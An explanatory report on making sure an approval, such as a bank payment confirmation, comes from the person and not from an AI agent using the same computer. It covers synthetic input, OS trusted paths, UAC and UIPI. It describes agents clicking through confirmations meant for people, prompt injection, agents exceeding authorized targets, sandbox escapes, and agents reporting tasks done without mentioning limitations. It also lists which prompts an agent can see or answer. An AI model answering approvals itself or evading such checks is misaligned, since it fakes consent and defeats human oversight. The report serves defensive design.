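# How to ensure that an approval comes from the person and not from the AI agent using the same computer

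## What does it mean for an approval to come from the person?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer for a person. Some agents use the same interface as the person, viewing the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop in which a model receives a screenshot and returns a list of actions, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. A program on the computer performs those actions and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Clicks and keystrokes that software produces in this way, without a physical device, are called synthetic input.

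An AI agent that uses a person's computer can reach the same websites and accounts as the person, so companies that make agents require approval before certain actions. An approval is a person's yes to one proposed action, given before the action runs. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and then ask immediately before a risky step, such as deleting data, sending a message or confirming a financial transaction. Under the same guidance, the person must take over for the last step of a password change, but the agent can log in to a site without asking again if the original request allowed it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, cannot permanently delete files until the person selects "Allow". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some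 form of approval at run time.

### A $200 payment

Suppose a bakery owner has an agent on a laptop and asks it to pay a $200 invoice emailed by a flour supplier. The agent opens the bank's website, fills in the supplier's account number and the amount, and stops. A dialog appears with the text "Send $200 to the flour supplier?" and two buttons, Confirm and Cancel. Confirm is clicked, and the bank sends the money.

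This is close to how current products are meant to behave. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for its Gemini models, includes a sample instruction for an agent sending money to enter the recipient and the amount, then stop and ask before clicking "Send".

The laptop here is the platform, the computer on which the agent runs and at which the person normally sits. The bank's server is the service, the program that carries out an action and checks its approval. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem with these same parties. The person can read the laptop's screen and type on its keyboard, but anything they tell the service has to pass through the laptop. When the service receives a message, it must work out whether the person was responsible for it, which informally means that the person saw the message and approved it. The message may include very little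 to go on. In Google's sample code, for example, the developer's program asks the person and then reports a yes to the model by setting one field to "true". The field holds no information about who answered.

For the owner's approval to do its job, three things must hold:

1. The yes came from the owner.
2. The owner saw the real action.
3. The action that the owner approved is the one that runs.

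Any one of them can fail while the other two hold. For example, the dialog could be accurate and the bank could pay exactly $200 to the flour supplier, but the owner was away from the desk and the agent pressed Confirm with a synthetic click. The money went to the right place, but the bank has a record of consent that nobody gave, and the same click would have approved a payment the owner did not want.

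The owner may also press Confirm in person and still be misled. If the agent wrote the dialog's text, the dialog can name the flour supplier while the payment waiting at the bank is to another account. The owner then approves an inaccurate description, and the bank makes the waiting payment. Moving the button to a phone does not solve this because, as Kodathala and colleagues observe, the agent can no longer click the button but still controls the wording.

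An approval can also be misused after the person gives it. Even if the dialog is truthful and the owner presses Confirm, the amount could change to $2,000 before the bank acts, or the same approval could release a second payment an hour later. This can happen when the approval names only a session or a tool (say, "the agent may use the payment page") and leaves out the recipient and the amount.

Kodathala and colleagues reduce this to a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken control of the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if it commits to exactly the action that runs. Neither their test nor the list above requires the owner to have thought hard about the payment. When people tire of prompts and confirm without reading, the approval still comes from them.

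### The agent's reach

Whether the agent could have given the approval itself depends on its reach, meaning everything it can read, write or operate, including screens, inboxes, files and stored credentials. Kodathala and colleagues include in this reach the agent's memory, every tool it can call, the chat in which it talks to its user, and the whole machine it runs on.

A person who approves one app can easily give the agent more access than they realize. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the documentation for screen control in its coding agent Claude Code, warns that approving a terminal program is equivalent to giving shell access, the ability to run commands on the machine. Approving Finder, the Mac's file browser, lets the agent read or write any file. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* adds that clicking a link in an email program may open a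 web browser that the person never approved.

If the agent can press the Confirm button, the laptop sends the bank the same message whether the owner or the agent presses it. The bank therefore cannot tell from the message who pressed the button. In probability terms, the message is equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and receiving the message does not change the odds. Any confidence the bank has that the owner pressed Confirm must rest on a prior belief that the agent would not, even though the approval was supposed to check the agent's conduct.

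This kind of dialog still has some use when the agent is working properly, because the agent will wait for an answer and the owner may notice that it has misread the invoice. But if an agent answers the dialog itself instead of waiting, the dialog provides no evidence that it did so.

Sending the approval request somewhere else helps only if the agent can't access the new place. If the bank emails a one-time code to the owner and the agent can read the owner's inbox, entering the code is no better evidence of the owner's approval than clicking the button was. Kodathala and colleagues likewise argue that credentials that would count as a separate factor in an ordinary login are not independent of the agent when they are on the agent's own machine.

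Some products already keep their own approval prompts away from the agent. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the page on screen control in its Codex app for the Mac, states that the feature cannot operate Codex itself or any terminal program, because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. It also cannot approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. In Claude Code, the prompts for app access appear in the terminal window, which the software leaves out of the screenshots the model receives.

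### Why designers assume a hostile agent

Most agents presumably wait for the person's answer most of the time. Designers still plan for an agent that doesn't, for several reasons, none of which depends on agents usually being malicious.

The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A language model receives the owner's request and the text of an invoice as one input, so it can treat a sentence in the invoice as an order from the owner. OpenAI therefore tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, and that everything the agent finds on the screen is untrusted. Google offers a check for planted instructions in each screenshot, but developers have to switch it on. Anthropic also scans for them and cautions that the attacks keep changing.

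Plain error is another reason. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a help page for Windows, lists both hallucination, in which a model produces false output, and planted instructions as risks of letting agents act. An agent can also overstep while doing roughly what it was told. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement about containment for agents, describes a hypothetical coding agent that has to update a website and decides that the fastest way is to change the live server's configuration. That may be a sensible way to finish the task, but it exceeds the authority the developer meant to give. Similarly, an agent told to get the flour invoice paid today could click through a confirmation dialog as just another step in the task.

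Finally, an agent may be misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals different from those its developers or users intended. Breckenridge and colleagues list misalignment, hallucination and prompt injection as reasons an agent's access to a user's accounts can work against the user.

They assume the worst case, an agent that is fully adversarial and controls the entire platform. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but defend it by pointing to the spread of agents into all kinds of computing platforms and to agents that have already escaped their sandboxes. The assumption is a standard for judging designs, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. It is useful because a protection that holds against a hostile agent also holds against a confused one or one following a planted instruction, so the designer does not have to guess which of these the system will face.

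It can require extra equipment even where a well-behaved agent would have done no harm. Relying on the agent's training would avoid that. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, but says that such guardrails are not absolute and recommends against giving it access to banking apps at all. Coming from Claude's developer, this advice suggests fairly strongly that good behaviour should not be the only safeguard for payments. Microsoft's announcement states the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority."

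Breckenridge and colleagues assume that even the hostile agent cannot physically touch a device. They acknowledge that a motivated person could rig up a machine to press buttons for it, but they regard having to do so as a significant barrier.

### Accounts, sessions, hashes and signatures

An operating system runs each program under a user account, which determines the files and settings the program may touch. Signing in to an account starts a session, which can have its own desktop, windows and clipboard, and one computer can run several sessions at once. If the agent works in the owner's session, it acts under the owner's identity. OpenAI warns that websites may treat what Codex does in a signed-in browser as coming from the user's account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session and the system can tag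 its processes so that an administrator can attribute them. The alternative is to give the agent its own account and session. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a separate session keeps the agent apart from the person's desktop, clipboard and input devices, and Windows records the agent's activity under the agent's identity. Microsoft planned this as one option within its Execution Containers, which reached general availability on Windows 11 in October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). However, Microsoft had said in June that the first release of the option would cover only non-interactive sessions.

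A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Kodathala and colleagues use SHA-256, which always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one character gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand for one exact payment. If the owner approved the digest of "$200 to the flour supplier", the bank can compute the digest of the payment it is about to make and check that the two match. Both sides must first write the payment in the same standard form, because putting the fields in a different order would change the digest. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard for this. Anyone who knows the details of the payment can compute its digest, so the digest doesn't show who approved the payment.

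A digital signature links a digest to a key. The signer has two mathematically related numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature from the digest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that digest, but nobody can feasibly make a valid new signature without the private key. Passkeys, which many websites now accept in place of passwords, work this way, with the private key held by an authenticator on the user's device. Suppose the owner's phone holds such a key and signs the digest of the $200 payment. The bank can then verify that this key signed this payment, and the check fails if the amount changes to $2,000. The signature proves that the key was used, so it is evidence of the owner's approval only if the agent cannot make the phone sign. It also doesn't prove what the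 owner saw because, as Kodathala and colleagues note, the authenticator signs the data it receives without displaying them, and the owner sees whatever the page shows.

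## How well can AI agents operate a screen, mouse and keyboard?

An agent can answer an approval dialog only if it can find the right button and press it. In 2024 even the best models often clicked in the wrong place, so an awkward interface would have stopped most of them. As of late 2026, several models make almost no mouse or keyboard mistakes in ordinary office programs. They still misread things, lose track of instructions and guess, but these errors don't prevent them from pressing Confirm.

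### The observe-and-act loop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the loop of looking and acting as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The computer's state includes every window, file and setting. At each step, the agent receives an observation that shows part of this state, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action. The action puts the computer in a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps (15 in the 2024 experiments).

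When the bakery owner's agent pays the flour invoice, its first observation might be a screenshot of the bank's payment page with an empty amount field. The agent clicks at the field's coordinates, checks in a new screenshot that the cursor is there, and types 200. A few steps later, a dialog with two buttons appears. The agent processes the dialog as another observation, and clicking Confirm is another action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a command such as "send email" has a clear meaning, while the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. A program that receives only the coordinates therefore can't tell an approval from any other click.

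Agents can read the screen in several ways. A screenshot shows what the person sees in any program, but the model has to work out where to click. An accessibility tree is a text description of the items on the screen, which operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. It lists each item's type, name, text, position and size, so the agent can look up the location of a button labelled "Confirm". Some programs support it poorly, and the full tree can be enormous, so Xie and colleagues removed most of it before passing the rest to a model. Browsers hold a similar description of each web page, often called the page structure or DOM. Developers can also combine the two approaches by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, so the model only has to name a number. This works less well on a spreadsheet, where hundreds of cells would each get a box.

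In 2024, the best model that received only the accessibility tree completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, while the best one working from plain screenshots completed 5.80%. Xie and colleagues nevertheless expected screenshots to work better in the long run, because they don't require any support from the software.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports results from December on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. These programs draw much of their interface as an image, so an agent can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page structure. Using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Keeping a Confirm button out of the accessibility tree would therefore do little to stop an agent from clicking it.

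### From 12% to 90% on OSWorld

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks on computers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks involve web browsing, email, office documents, image editing and similar work, and 101 of them need more than one program. Many begin with files already open. When the agent stops, a script checks the computer to see whether the task was done, for instance whether Amazon's cookies were deleted from the browser. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognizing that they can't be done. Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students who had not seen them before. The students completed about 72%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task.

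XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, later fixed more than 300 reported problems. According to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the best system in July 2025 completed 60.76% of the tasks in the corrected version. DevStyler reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026, which is above the students' score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without an accessibility tree or the option to act through code. A Chinese system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, leads the full table at 90.2%.

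The comparison with people is only approximate, since the students worked on the tasks before the repairs. Scores may also have little room left to rise, because Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the scoring script.

The same review gives several reasons not to treat these scores as a measure of skill with a mouse. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps. About 15% need only a terminal, where the agent types commands, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. Many instructions are so vague that the hard part is guessing what they mean. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that each task has the same starting state and goal every time, so a high score doesn't show how an agent copes when either changes.

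OSWorld's scripts check only the result, which is the benchmark's most important gap for approvals. Epoch AI notes that a model isn't penalized for reaching the right final state through unintended actions. An agent that clicked through a confirmation meant for the person would presumably earn the same credit as one that waited. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also scores the steps, using more than 2,800 intermediate goals. Claude Opus 5 gets 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Failures across models include irrelevant actions and misplaced clicks. But this score doesn't measure respect for approvals either, because a step can help complete the task without the person having authorized it.

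### Longer jobs, and the errors that remain

The lab's successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), is much harder. It has 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading untidy receipts, tracing an order through email and a bank account, and reacting to a message that arrives partway through. The agent can ask a simulated user questions. The strict score counts only fully completed jobs, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, with about 27 checkpoints per job.

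When the benchmark appeared in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. Three months later, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial, though Steel.dev, which keeps a table of results, cautions that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a partial score of 72.6% on the jobs that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per job in a simulation. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

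Agents' Last Exam, another demanding test, has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents work in real programs through both graphical windows and a terminal. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that its November successor scored 5.2 points higher, which makes 64.5%.

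Agents that score lower on long jobs can still answer an approval dialog, because it takes only one click. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents handled individual actions well but failed because they dropped constraints, missed new information, skipped checks and guessed when they should have asked the user. An agent that guesses instead of asking may also answer the dialog itself. This weakness may have shrunk, since the models in that study are some months old and OpenAI describes Astra as better at asking when the answer could change the outcome.

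The December results from Artificial Analysis are similar on this point. Five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For the seven models that the company examined closely, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations.

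These errors matter even when the agent waits for the person to answer. If the bakery's agent misreads a digit of the flour supplier's account number, it may well repeat the wrong digit in its request for approval and then report that the payment went through.

### Where agents run, and when they stop

Some agents, including OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac and Anthropic's Claude Code, can work in the person's own session. This is convenient for the bakery owner, who has already signed in to the bank, and it gives the agent the widest access.

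A developer can instead give the agent a separate browser, as Artificial Analysis did in its tests. The agents had no direct access to files, but the browser was connected to a real OneDrive folder, and they could open and change the documents in it. A separate browser keeps an agent away from the rest of the desktop, but the agent can still use any account signed in to that browser.

The computer an agent operates may also be in a data centre. XLANG Lab runs up to 50 test machines at once on Amazon's cloud service, and a company can run working agents in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell computer use as a tool for developers. The developer's own software carries out the clicks, so the developer decides where it runs. Using a cloud machine protects the files on the owner's laptop, but if the owner signs in to the bank on the cloud machine, the agent can still press the bank's buttons.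 Windows can also give the agent a separate account and session on the person's own computer.

Many agents can also act without the screen. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the top models scored two to three points higher when they edited the files with code, at a third to a half of the cost. This gives developers a good reason to provide code tools, and an agent that has them may never need to open the window where a confirmation would have appeared.

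The makers' rules about asking before payments and deletions depend partly on the model's judgement. OpenAI says that Astra, in Codex, can ask a question while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions, which the model has to recognize.

OpenAI also runs separate monitoring software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and halts work that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, the person may then have to review the action before the agent continues. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, though Astra never did.

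### Why a puzzle does not show that a person is present

Websites have long used puzzles called CAPTCHAs, such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs, to tell people from programs. Adding one to the payment dialog would help only if people passed it much more often than agents did.

If the bank required a short computer task like those in OSWorld before each payment, a pass would be slight evidence that a person had not done the task. The students passed about 72% of such tasks and Claude Fable 5 passes 86%, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.72/0.86, or about 0.84. The two rates come from different versions of the benchmark, so the exact figure means little, but a ratio anywhere near 1 makes the test useless. Asking the user to find a button is no better. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how well models locate items on a screen, Astra scores 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6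 Sol.

XLANG Lab reported in 2025 that CAPTCHAs and other bot checks had blocked some of OSWorld's tasks, which is some evidence against agents' ability to operate a computer. But several generations of models have been released since then, and some of the sites refused connections because of their network address, not the agent's skill.

The bank could not rely on unfamiliar puzzles to stop an agent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in situations that a model has not met before. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the score falls to 62.7% when the model runs in the standard software used for every company's models. A new puzzle may therefore still stop some agents in some set-ups, but the bank cannot know which model is on the owner's laptop or what software it runs in, so it would have to plan for the stronger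 case.

A designer could also build a puzzle around one of the few things that the best models still do badly. In the office tests, the leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that involved following a drawn line. A line-following puzzle might work today, but it would need replacing whenever a new model learned to solve it. Any puzzle hard enough to stop agents will also block some customers.

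Even a puzzle that no agent could solve would show only that a person had solved it, not that the owner had agreed to the payment. Unlike the agent, the owner has a body and can press the laptop's physical keys or pick up a phone. An approval can use that difference only if the platform or the service can detect it.

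## Can the operating system tell the person's input from the agent's?

The operating system receives every key press on the owner's laptop before the browser does, so it is well placed to tell a physical press from a synthetic one. It can also prevent the agent from accessing some windows. macOS, Windows and Linux do both to some extent, mostly to protect passwords and administrator rights, but none of their standard protections covers a Confirm button on a bank's web page.

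### The trusted path in the Orange Book

The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. On a shared computer, a program could fill the screen with a copy of the login prompt and record the password that the next person typed. This trick, called login spoofing, works because other programs can draw the same screen as the real login program.

The US Department of Defense addressed this problem in a 1983 standard for evaluating computer security, revised in 1985 and usually called the Orange Book. The standard sorts systems into classes and requires those in class B2 and above to have a trusted path. This is a connection between a person and a trusted component, and other software can neither imitate nor alter the connection. In the Orange Book, the trusted component is the "trusted computing base", meaning all the parts of the system that enforce its security rules.

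Class B2 requires the path for logging in, and only the user may start it. Class B3 requires it whenever the user needs a definite connection to the trusted computing base, such as when changing a security level. B3 also requires the path to be isolated and "unmistakably distinguishable" from other paths, and the trusted computing base to be small enough for people to analyse and test.

The bakery owner approves the flour payment long after signing in, so a path that met only the B2 rule would not help, but a B3 path could. Under both rules, the person opens the path. With an ordinary approval dialog, a program opens the dialog, and the owner has to judge from its looks whether it is genuine.

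### Secure attention keys

A secure attention key is a key combination, such as Ctrl-Alt-Del on Windows, that always brings up the real login or security screen. The designers of Windows NT wanted a combination that no application could intercept. According to Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), Ctrl-Alt-Del was the only combination that no program on the market already used, because pressing it restarted the computer.

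Winlogon, the Windows component that handles signing in, registers the key combination as it starts, before any other program can claim it. According to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, Winlogon also creates separate desktops for itself and for the user's applications, and it switches the screen to its own desktop when someone presses the keys. The signed-in user has full access only to the application desktop, according to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*. An agent running in that user's session has the same access, so Winlogon's desktop is closed to it too.

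If Windows itself is intact, the person can trust the screen that follows the key press, but they have to remember to press the keys. Administrators can drop the requirement to press them at sign-in, and Microsoft's *Interactive logon* warns that malware could then imitate the sign-in dialog and capture a password. Software can also simulate the key combination if the computer's security policy allows it, so whether the combination must come from a physical key press depends partly on that policy.

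Linux has had several secure attention keys. *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001) describes one that kills every program that could be posing as the login screen. That includes the X server, which draws the graphical desktop, so pressing the key while working would close every open window. The Orange Book requires a trusted path only from class B2 upward, not from C2 as Morton had heard. Morton had also heard that this key was not a "true SAK", but did not know why.

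A less drastic key arrived in December 2024 with version 257 of systemd, the software that manages services and sessions on most Linux computers. According to *Systemd 257 released* (2024), pressing Ctrl-Alt-Shift-Esc makes systemd's login component signal that the user wants a secure login dialog, unless an administrator has switched this off. Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's creators, explained that the component watches the input devices continuously, whichever session is in the foreground. The program that draws the login screen is then supposed to detect the signal and switch to that screen. The guarantee holds only if the program does this, as GNOME's has since version 47.

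These keys protect passwords, but a person can't use them to approve a payment, because the bank has no way to display one on Winlogon's desktop or the Linux login screen.

### The Windows secure desktop

Windows uses a protected desktop for one kind of approval. User Account Control (UAC) asks for consent before a program gets administrator rights, for instance to install software, a step Microsoft calls elevation. By default the prompt appears on the secure desktop, where, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, only trusted system processes run. An agent in the owner's session therefore can't read the prompt, draw over it or click its buttons. Microsoft says this helps against imitation prompts that collect passwords and false mouse pointers that mislead people into pressing Allow.

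The prompt appears when a program triggers it, not when the person presses a secure attention key. Another program can still draw a lookalike on the ordinary desktop. Pressing the lookalike's button grants no administrator rights, but a person might type a password into it. Windows has an optional policy, *Require trusted path for credential entry*, that makes people enter Windows credentials on the secure desktop for tasks other than signing in. Unless an administrator has turned it on, people may be typing those credentials in their own session, where malicious code could capture them.

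A yes on the secure desktop also approves the program rather than any particular change it will make. According to Microsoft's *UAC Architecture*, Windows responds to consent by starting the program with an administrator's full access. Judged by the three conditions for the flour payment, the secure desktop is good evidence that the yes came from a person at the computer, but it doesn't limit the program to one action.

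Users can also weaken UAC by choosing either of two notification levels that Microsoft doesn't recommend. One shows the prompt without dimming the desktop or pausing other tasks. The other, the lowest of the four levels, turns the prompts off, so Windows automatically approves requests from administrators and denies those from standard users.

### Separating programs by privilege

On the ordinary desktop, Windows relies on integrity levels, which Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes as labels that the system attaches to running programs and the things they use. A standard user's programs run at medium integrity, and elevated programs run at a higher level. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stops a program from sending messages to the windows of a higher-level program or installing code (a hook) in it to intercept its input.

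The same rule applies to SendInput, the Windows function that produces synthetic clicks and keystrokes. A program can send them only to programs at an equal or lower integrity level. If UIPI blocks a click, the error code does not give the reason, so an agent might discover the failure only from its next screenshot.

UIPI protects an administrator's tools from an ordinary agent, but not the bank's page, because the agent and the browser normally run at the same level. Microsoft's *Only elevate UIAccess applications that are installed in secure locations* confirms that UIPI does not restrict communication between programs at the same level.

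### Labels on synthetic input

An operating system could let synthetic clicks through but label them, as Windows does to some extent. A program that monitors the mouse or keyboard at a low level receives a flag with each event that shows whether software injected it, but most programs never check it. Microsoft describes SendInput, the Windows function that generates synthetic input, as a "backdoor" into the mechanism that mouse and keyboard drivers use, so a synthetic click normally works just like a real one.

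Browsers also label every event on a web page with a property called isTrusted, which is true if the browser produced the event and false if a script on the page did. A bank's website can use it to ignore clicks made by a script. But when the agent clicks through the operating system, the browser receives ordinary mouse input and produces the event itself, so isTrusted is true whether the agent or the owner clicked.

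A bank could write its own desktop program that checks the Windows flag and refuses injected clicks on Confirm. That would stop a well-behaved agent from answering by mistake, which might be reason enough to do it. It would not stop an agent that controls the whole platform, because the bank's server would still receive the report of the click only through the laptop.

### Permissions on macOS, X11 and Wayland

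macOS grants control to applications and not to individual clicks. Before an application can operate other applications, the person must allow it under "Accessibility" in the system settings. Recording the screen needs a separate permission. An agent that works from screenshots needs both. Once it has them it can work across the person's applications until the person withdraws the permission, so the system has established that the owner once allowed the agent to click, and not that the owner made a particular click.

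A person does at least have to grant the permissions at the start. OpenAI says Codex cannot approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts, which matters because an agent that could approve them could give itself more access.

One of Linux's two very different arrangements is X11, the window system that its desktops used for decades. X11 dates from a time when designers treated all programs on one screen as trusted. By default, any program connected to the display, including an agent, can read other programs' windows, see what the person types and send its own input without asking permission.

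Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most current desktops, leaves control of input and screen capture to the compositor, the program that combines the windows into one picture. An ordinary program can read only its own windows and the input meant for it. To capture or control anything else on the screen, it has to go through the compositor, usually through a system dialog in which the person chooses what to share. Older programs that still use X11 inside a Wayland session can generally read one another's windows and input.

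The difference between X11 and Wayland is large for malware but smaller for the bakery's agent, because the owner installed the agent to operate the screen and will presumably grant it the permissions it needs. Once it has them, it can press Confirm on Wayland as it could on X11.

### A button that belongs to the system

*User-Driven Access Control*, a 2012 paper by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, proposes a design that comes closer to what the owner needs. The operating system controls the button and treats a real press on it as permission. For example, a photo application that needs the camera reserves a space in its window, and the system fills the space with a camera button, which the researchers call an access control gadget. When the person presses it, the system takes one picture and gives it to the application. The application can't save the permission and use the camera later.

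The design depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce rules in both directions. So that the person sees the real button:

- no application can change the gadget's pixels
- the gadget works only while all of it is visible
- it must have been in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that it can't appear under a finger that is already on its way down

The kernel delivers input from physical devices only to the application in use, and no application can generate input for another. A forged gadget achieves little, because pressing it grants no permission.

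Roesner and colleagues built this into ServiceOS, a research operating system, by adding about 2,500 lines of code. Among 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox, they then identified those involving access to the user's files, devices and other resources. By their analysis, the design would have prevented 36 of 44 such flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox, including all seven that involved faking a user's actions. These figures come from comparing the design with reports of flaws, which is weaker evidence than attacking the prototype would have been.

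They also surveyed 186 people about applications that use the camera, the person's location or text messages. On average across these resources, most respondents believed that an application could not use the resource until the person pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to. People already seem to expect a button to work roughly this way.

The idea extends to payments, because applications can supply gadgets for their own services. A bank's application could offer a gadget that displays "$200 to the flour supplier" and releases exactly that payment once. This would meet all three conditions on the laptop if the kernel is sound, as the researchers assume. It would not help an owner who mistook a malicious application for the bank's, a problem the researchers leave aside. They also accept that a dishonest application could build a gadget into a game and trick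 people into pressing it.

A larger obstacle is that the ban on generating input for other applications would stop a computer-use agent from working at all. A more practical rule would let the agent click anywhere except on gadgets. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) adapted user-driven access control to unmodified operating systems, but mainstream desktop systems do not offer banks a payment gadget.

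### Why systems cannot simply refuse synthetic input

Some people can approve a payment only through synthetic input. Someone who can't use a mouse might say "click Confirm" to a voice-control program, which then produces the click. The approval is genuine even though the click is synthetic. A rule that rejected all synthetic input would prevent this person from approving payments. Labeling a click as synthetic wouldn't be evidence that the agent made it either, because this person's own clicks would get the same label.

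Windows handles this with an exception called UIAccess. Screen readers, which turn the screen's contents into speech or braille, need to work with sign-in and elevation prompts as well as ordinary windows. A program with UIAccess can therefore send input to any application window and read input at every integrity level. Microsoft requires such a program to have a verified digital signature and, by default, to be installed in a protected folder such as Program Files. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) explains that these requirements exist because UIAccess bypasses UIPI.

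Remote support has the same difficulty. When a technician is helping over Windows Remote Assistance and an elevation prompt appears on the secure desktop, Windows pauses the technician's session. The person at the computer can tick a box that lets the technician answer such prompts, but ticking it brings up another elevation prompt, which requires an administrator password that an ordinary office worker doesn't have. Microsoft's *Allow UIAccess applications to prompt for elevation without using the secure desktop* describes a setting that avoids this by letting UIAccess programs move standard users' prompts to the ordinary desktop.

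Microsoft leaves the setting off by default because turning it on makes it easier for a malicious program to intercept what passes through the prompt. The US defence configuration rules for Windows Server 2022, as published by STIG Viewer (2026), also require it to be off. An organization that turns it on to help its support staff gives up part of the protection for everyone who uses the machines where it is on.

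AI agents use the same interfaces as these tools, including the accessibility tree and the Mac permission to control other applications. Windows can check who signed a program and where it is installed, but neither fact shows whether a person or a model chose a given click. The same program might relay clicks from both. If a voice-control program used a language model to interpret vague requests, it would be hard even to say where the person's decision ended.

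Roesner and colleagues offer a partial solution by letting the kernel recognize certain spoken commands as permission. A person who can speak but not press a button could then approve an action without help from another program. This would be less helpful to someone who relies on a screen reader to learn what the request is, because the screen reader would still have to be trustworthy.

### What Microsoft counts as a security boundary

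A protection can usually work without its maker promising that it will withstand an attacker. Microsoft is unusually explicit about this distinction in its servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in May 2026. The criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to fix reported flaws that break a boundary if they are serious enough. The boundaries include those between processes, users, logon sessions and virtual machines.

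Microsoft does not list UAC as a security boundary. It classes UAC as a "defense-in-depth" feature, one that adds protection but may have limits by design, and by default does not issue security updates for ways around it. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft's criteria name it as one, and they do not mention UIPI by name.

The reasoning goes back to Windows Vista. Mark Russinovich, then a technical fellow at Microsoft, wrote that Vista made "tradeoffs between security and convenience", as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature*. Vista's designers had deliberately left openings between integrity levels to keep older programs working. Russinovich concluded that neither elevation nor integrity levels defined a security boundary.

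UAC's secure desktop still stops an agent that has misread its instructions or that clicks through every dialog. The classification matters when a designer relies on UAC to contain a hostile agent, because Microsoft has declined to guarantee that UAC will do so.

The process boundary doesn't protect the bank's page from an agent's click on Confirm. It forbids an unauthorized program from tampering with another program's code or data, but a click is ordinary input that the browser is meant to receive. The boundaries between users and between sessions are more promising, and a separate account for the agent would use both.

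### Which prompts could the agent answer?

Suppose the bakery's agent runs in the owner's Windows session at the ordinary integrity level, without administrator rights or UIAccess. The table shows what the design of Windows would allow it to do with each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Can the agent see it? | Can the agent answer it? | Does the $200 payment trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm dialog on the bank's web page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
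| Screen that follows Ctrl-Alt-Del | No | No | No |
| UAC prompt on the secure desktop | No | No | No |
| UAC prompt on the ordinary desktop | Yes | No | No |
| Payment gadget in a system like ServiceOS | No | No | Only if the bank supplied one |

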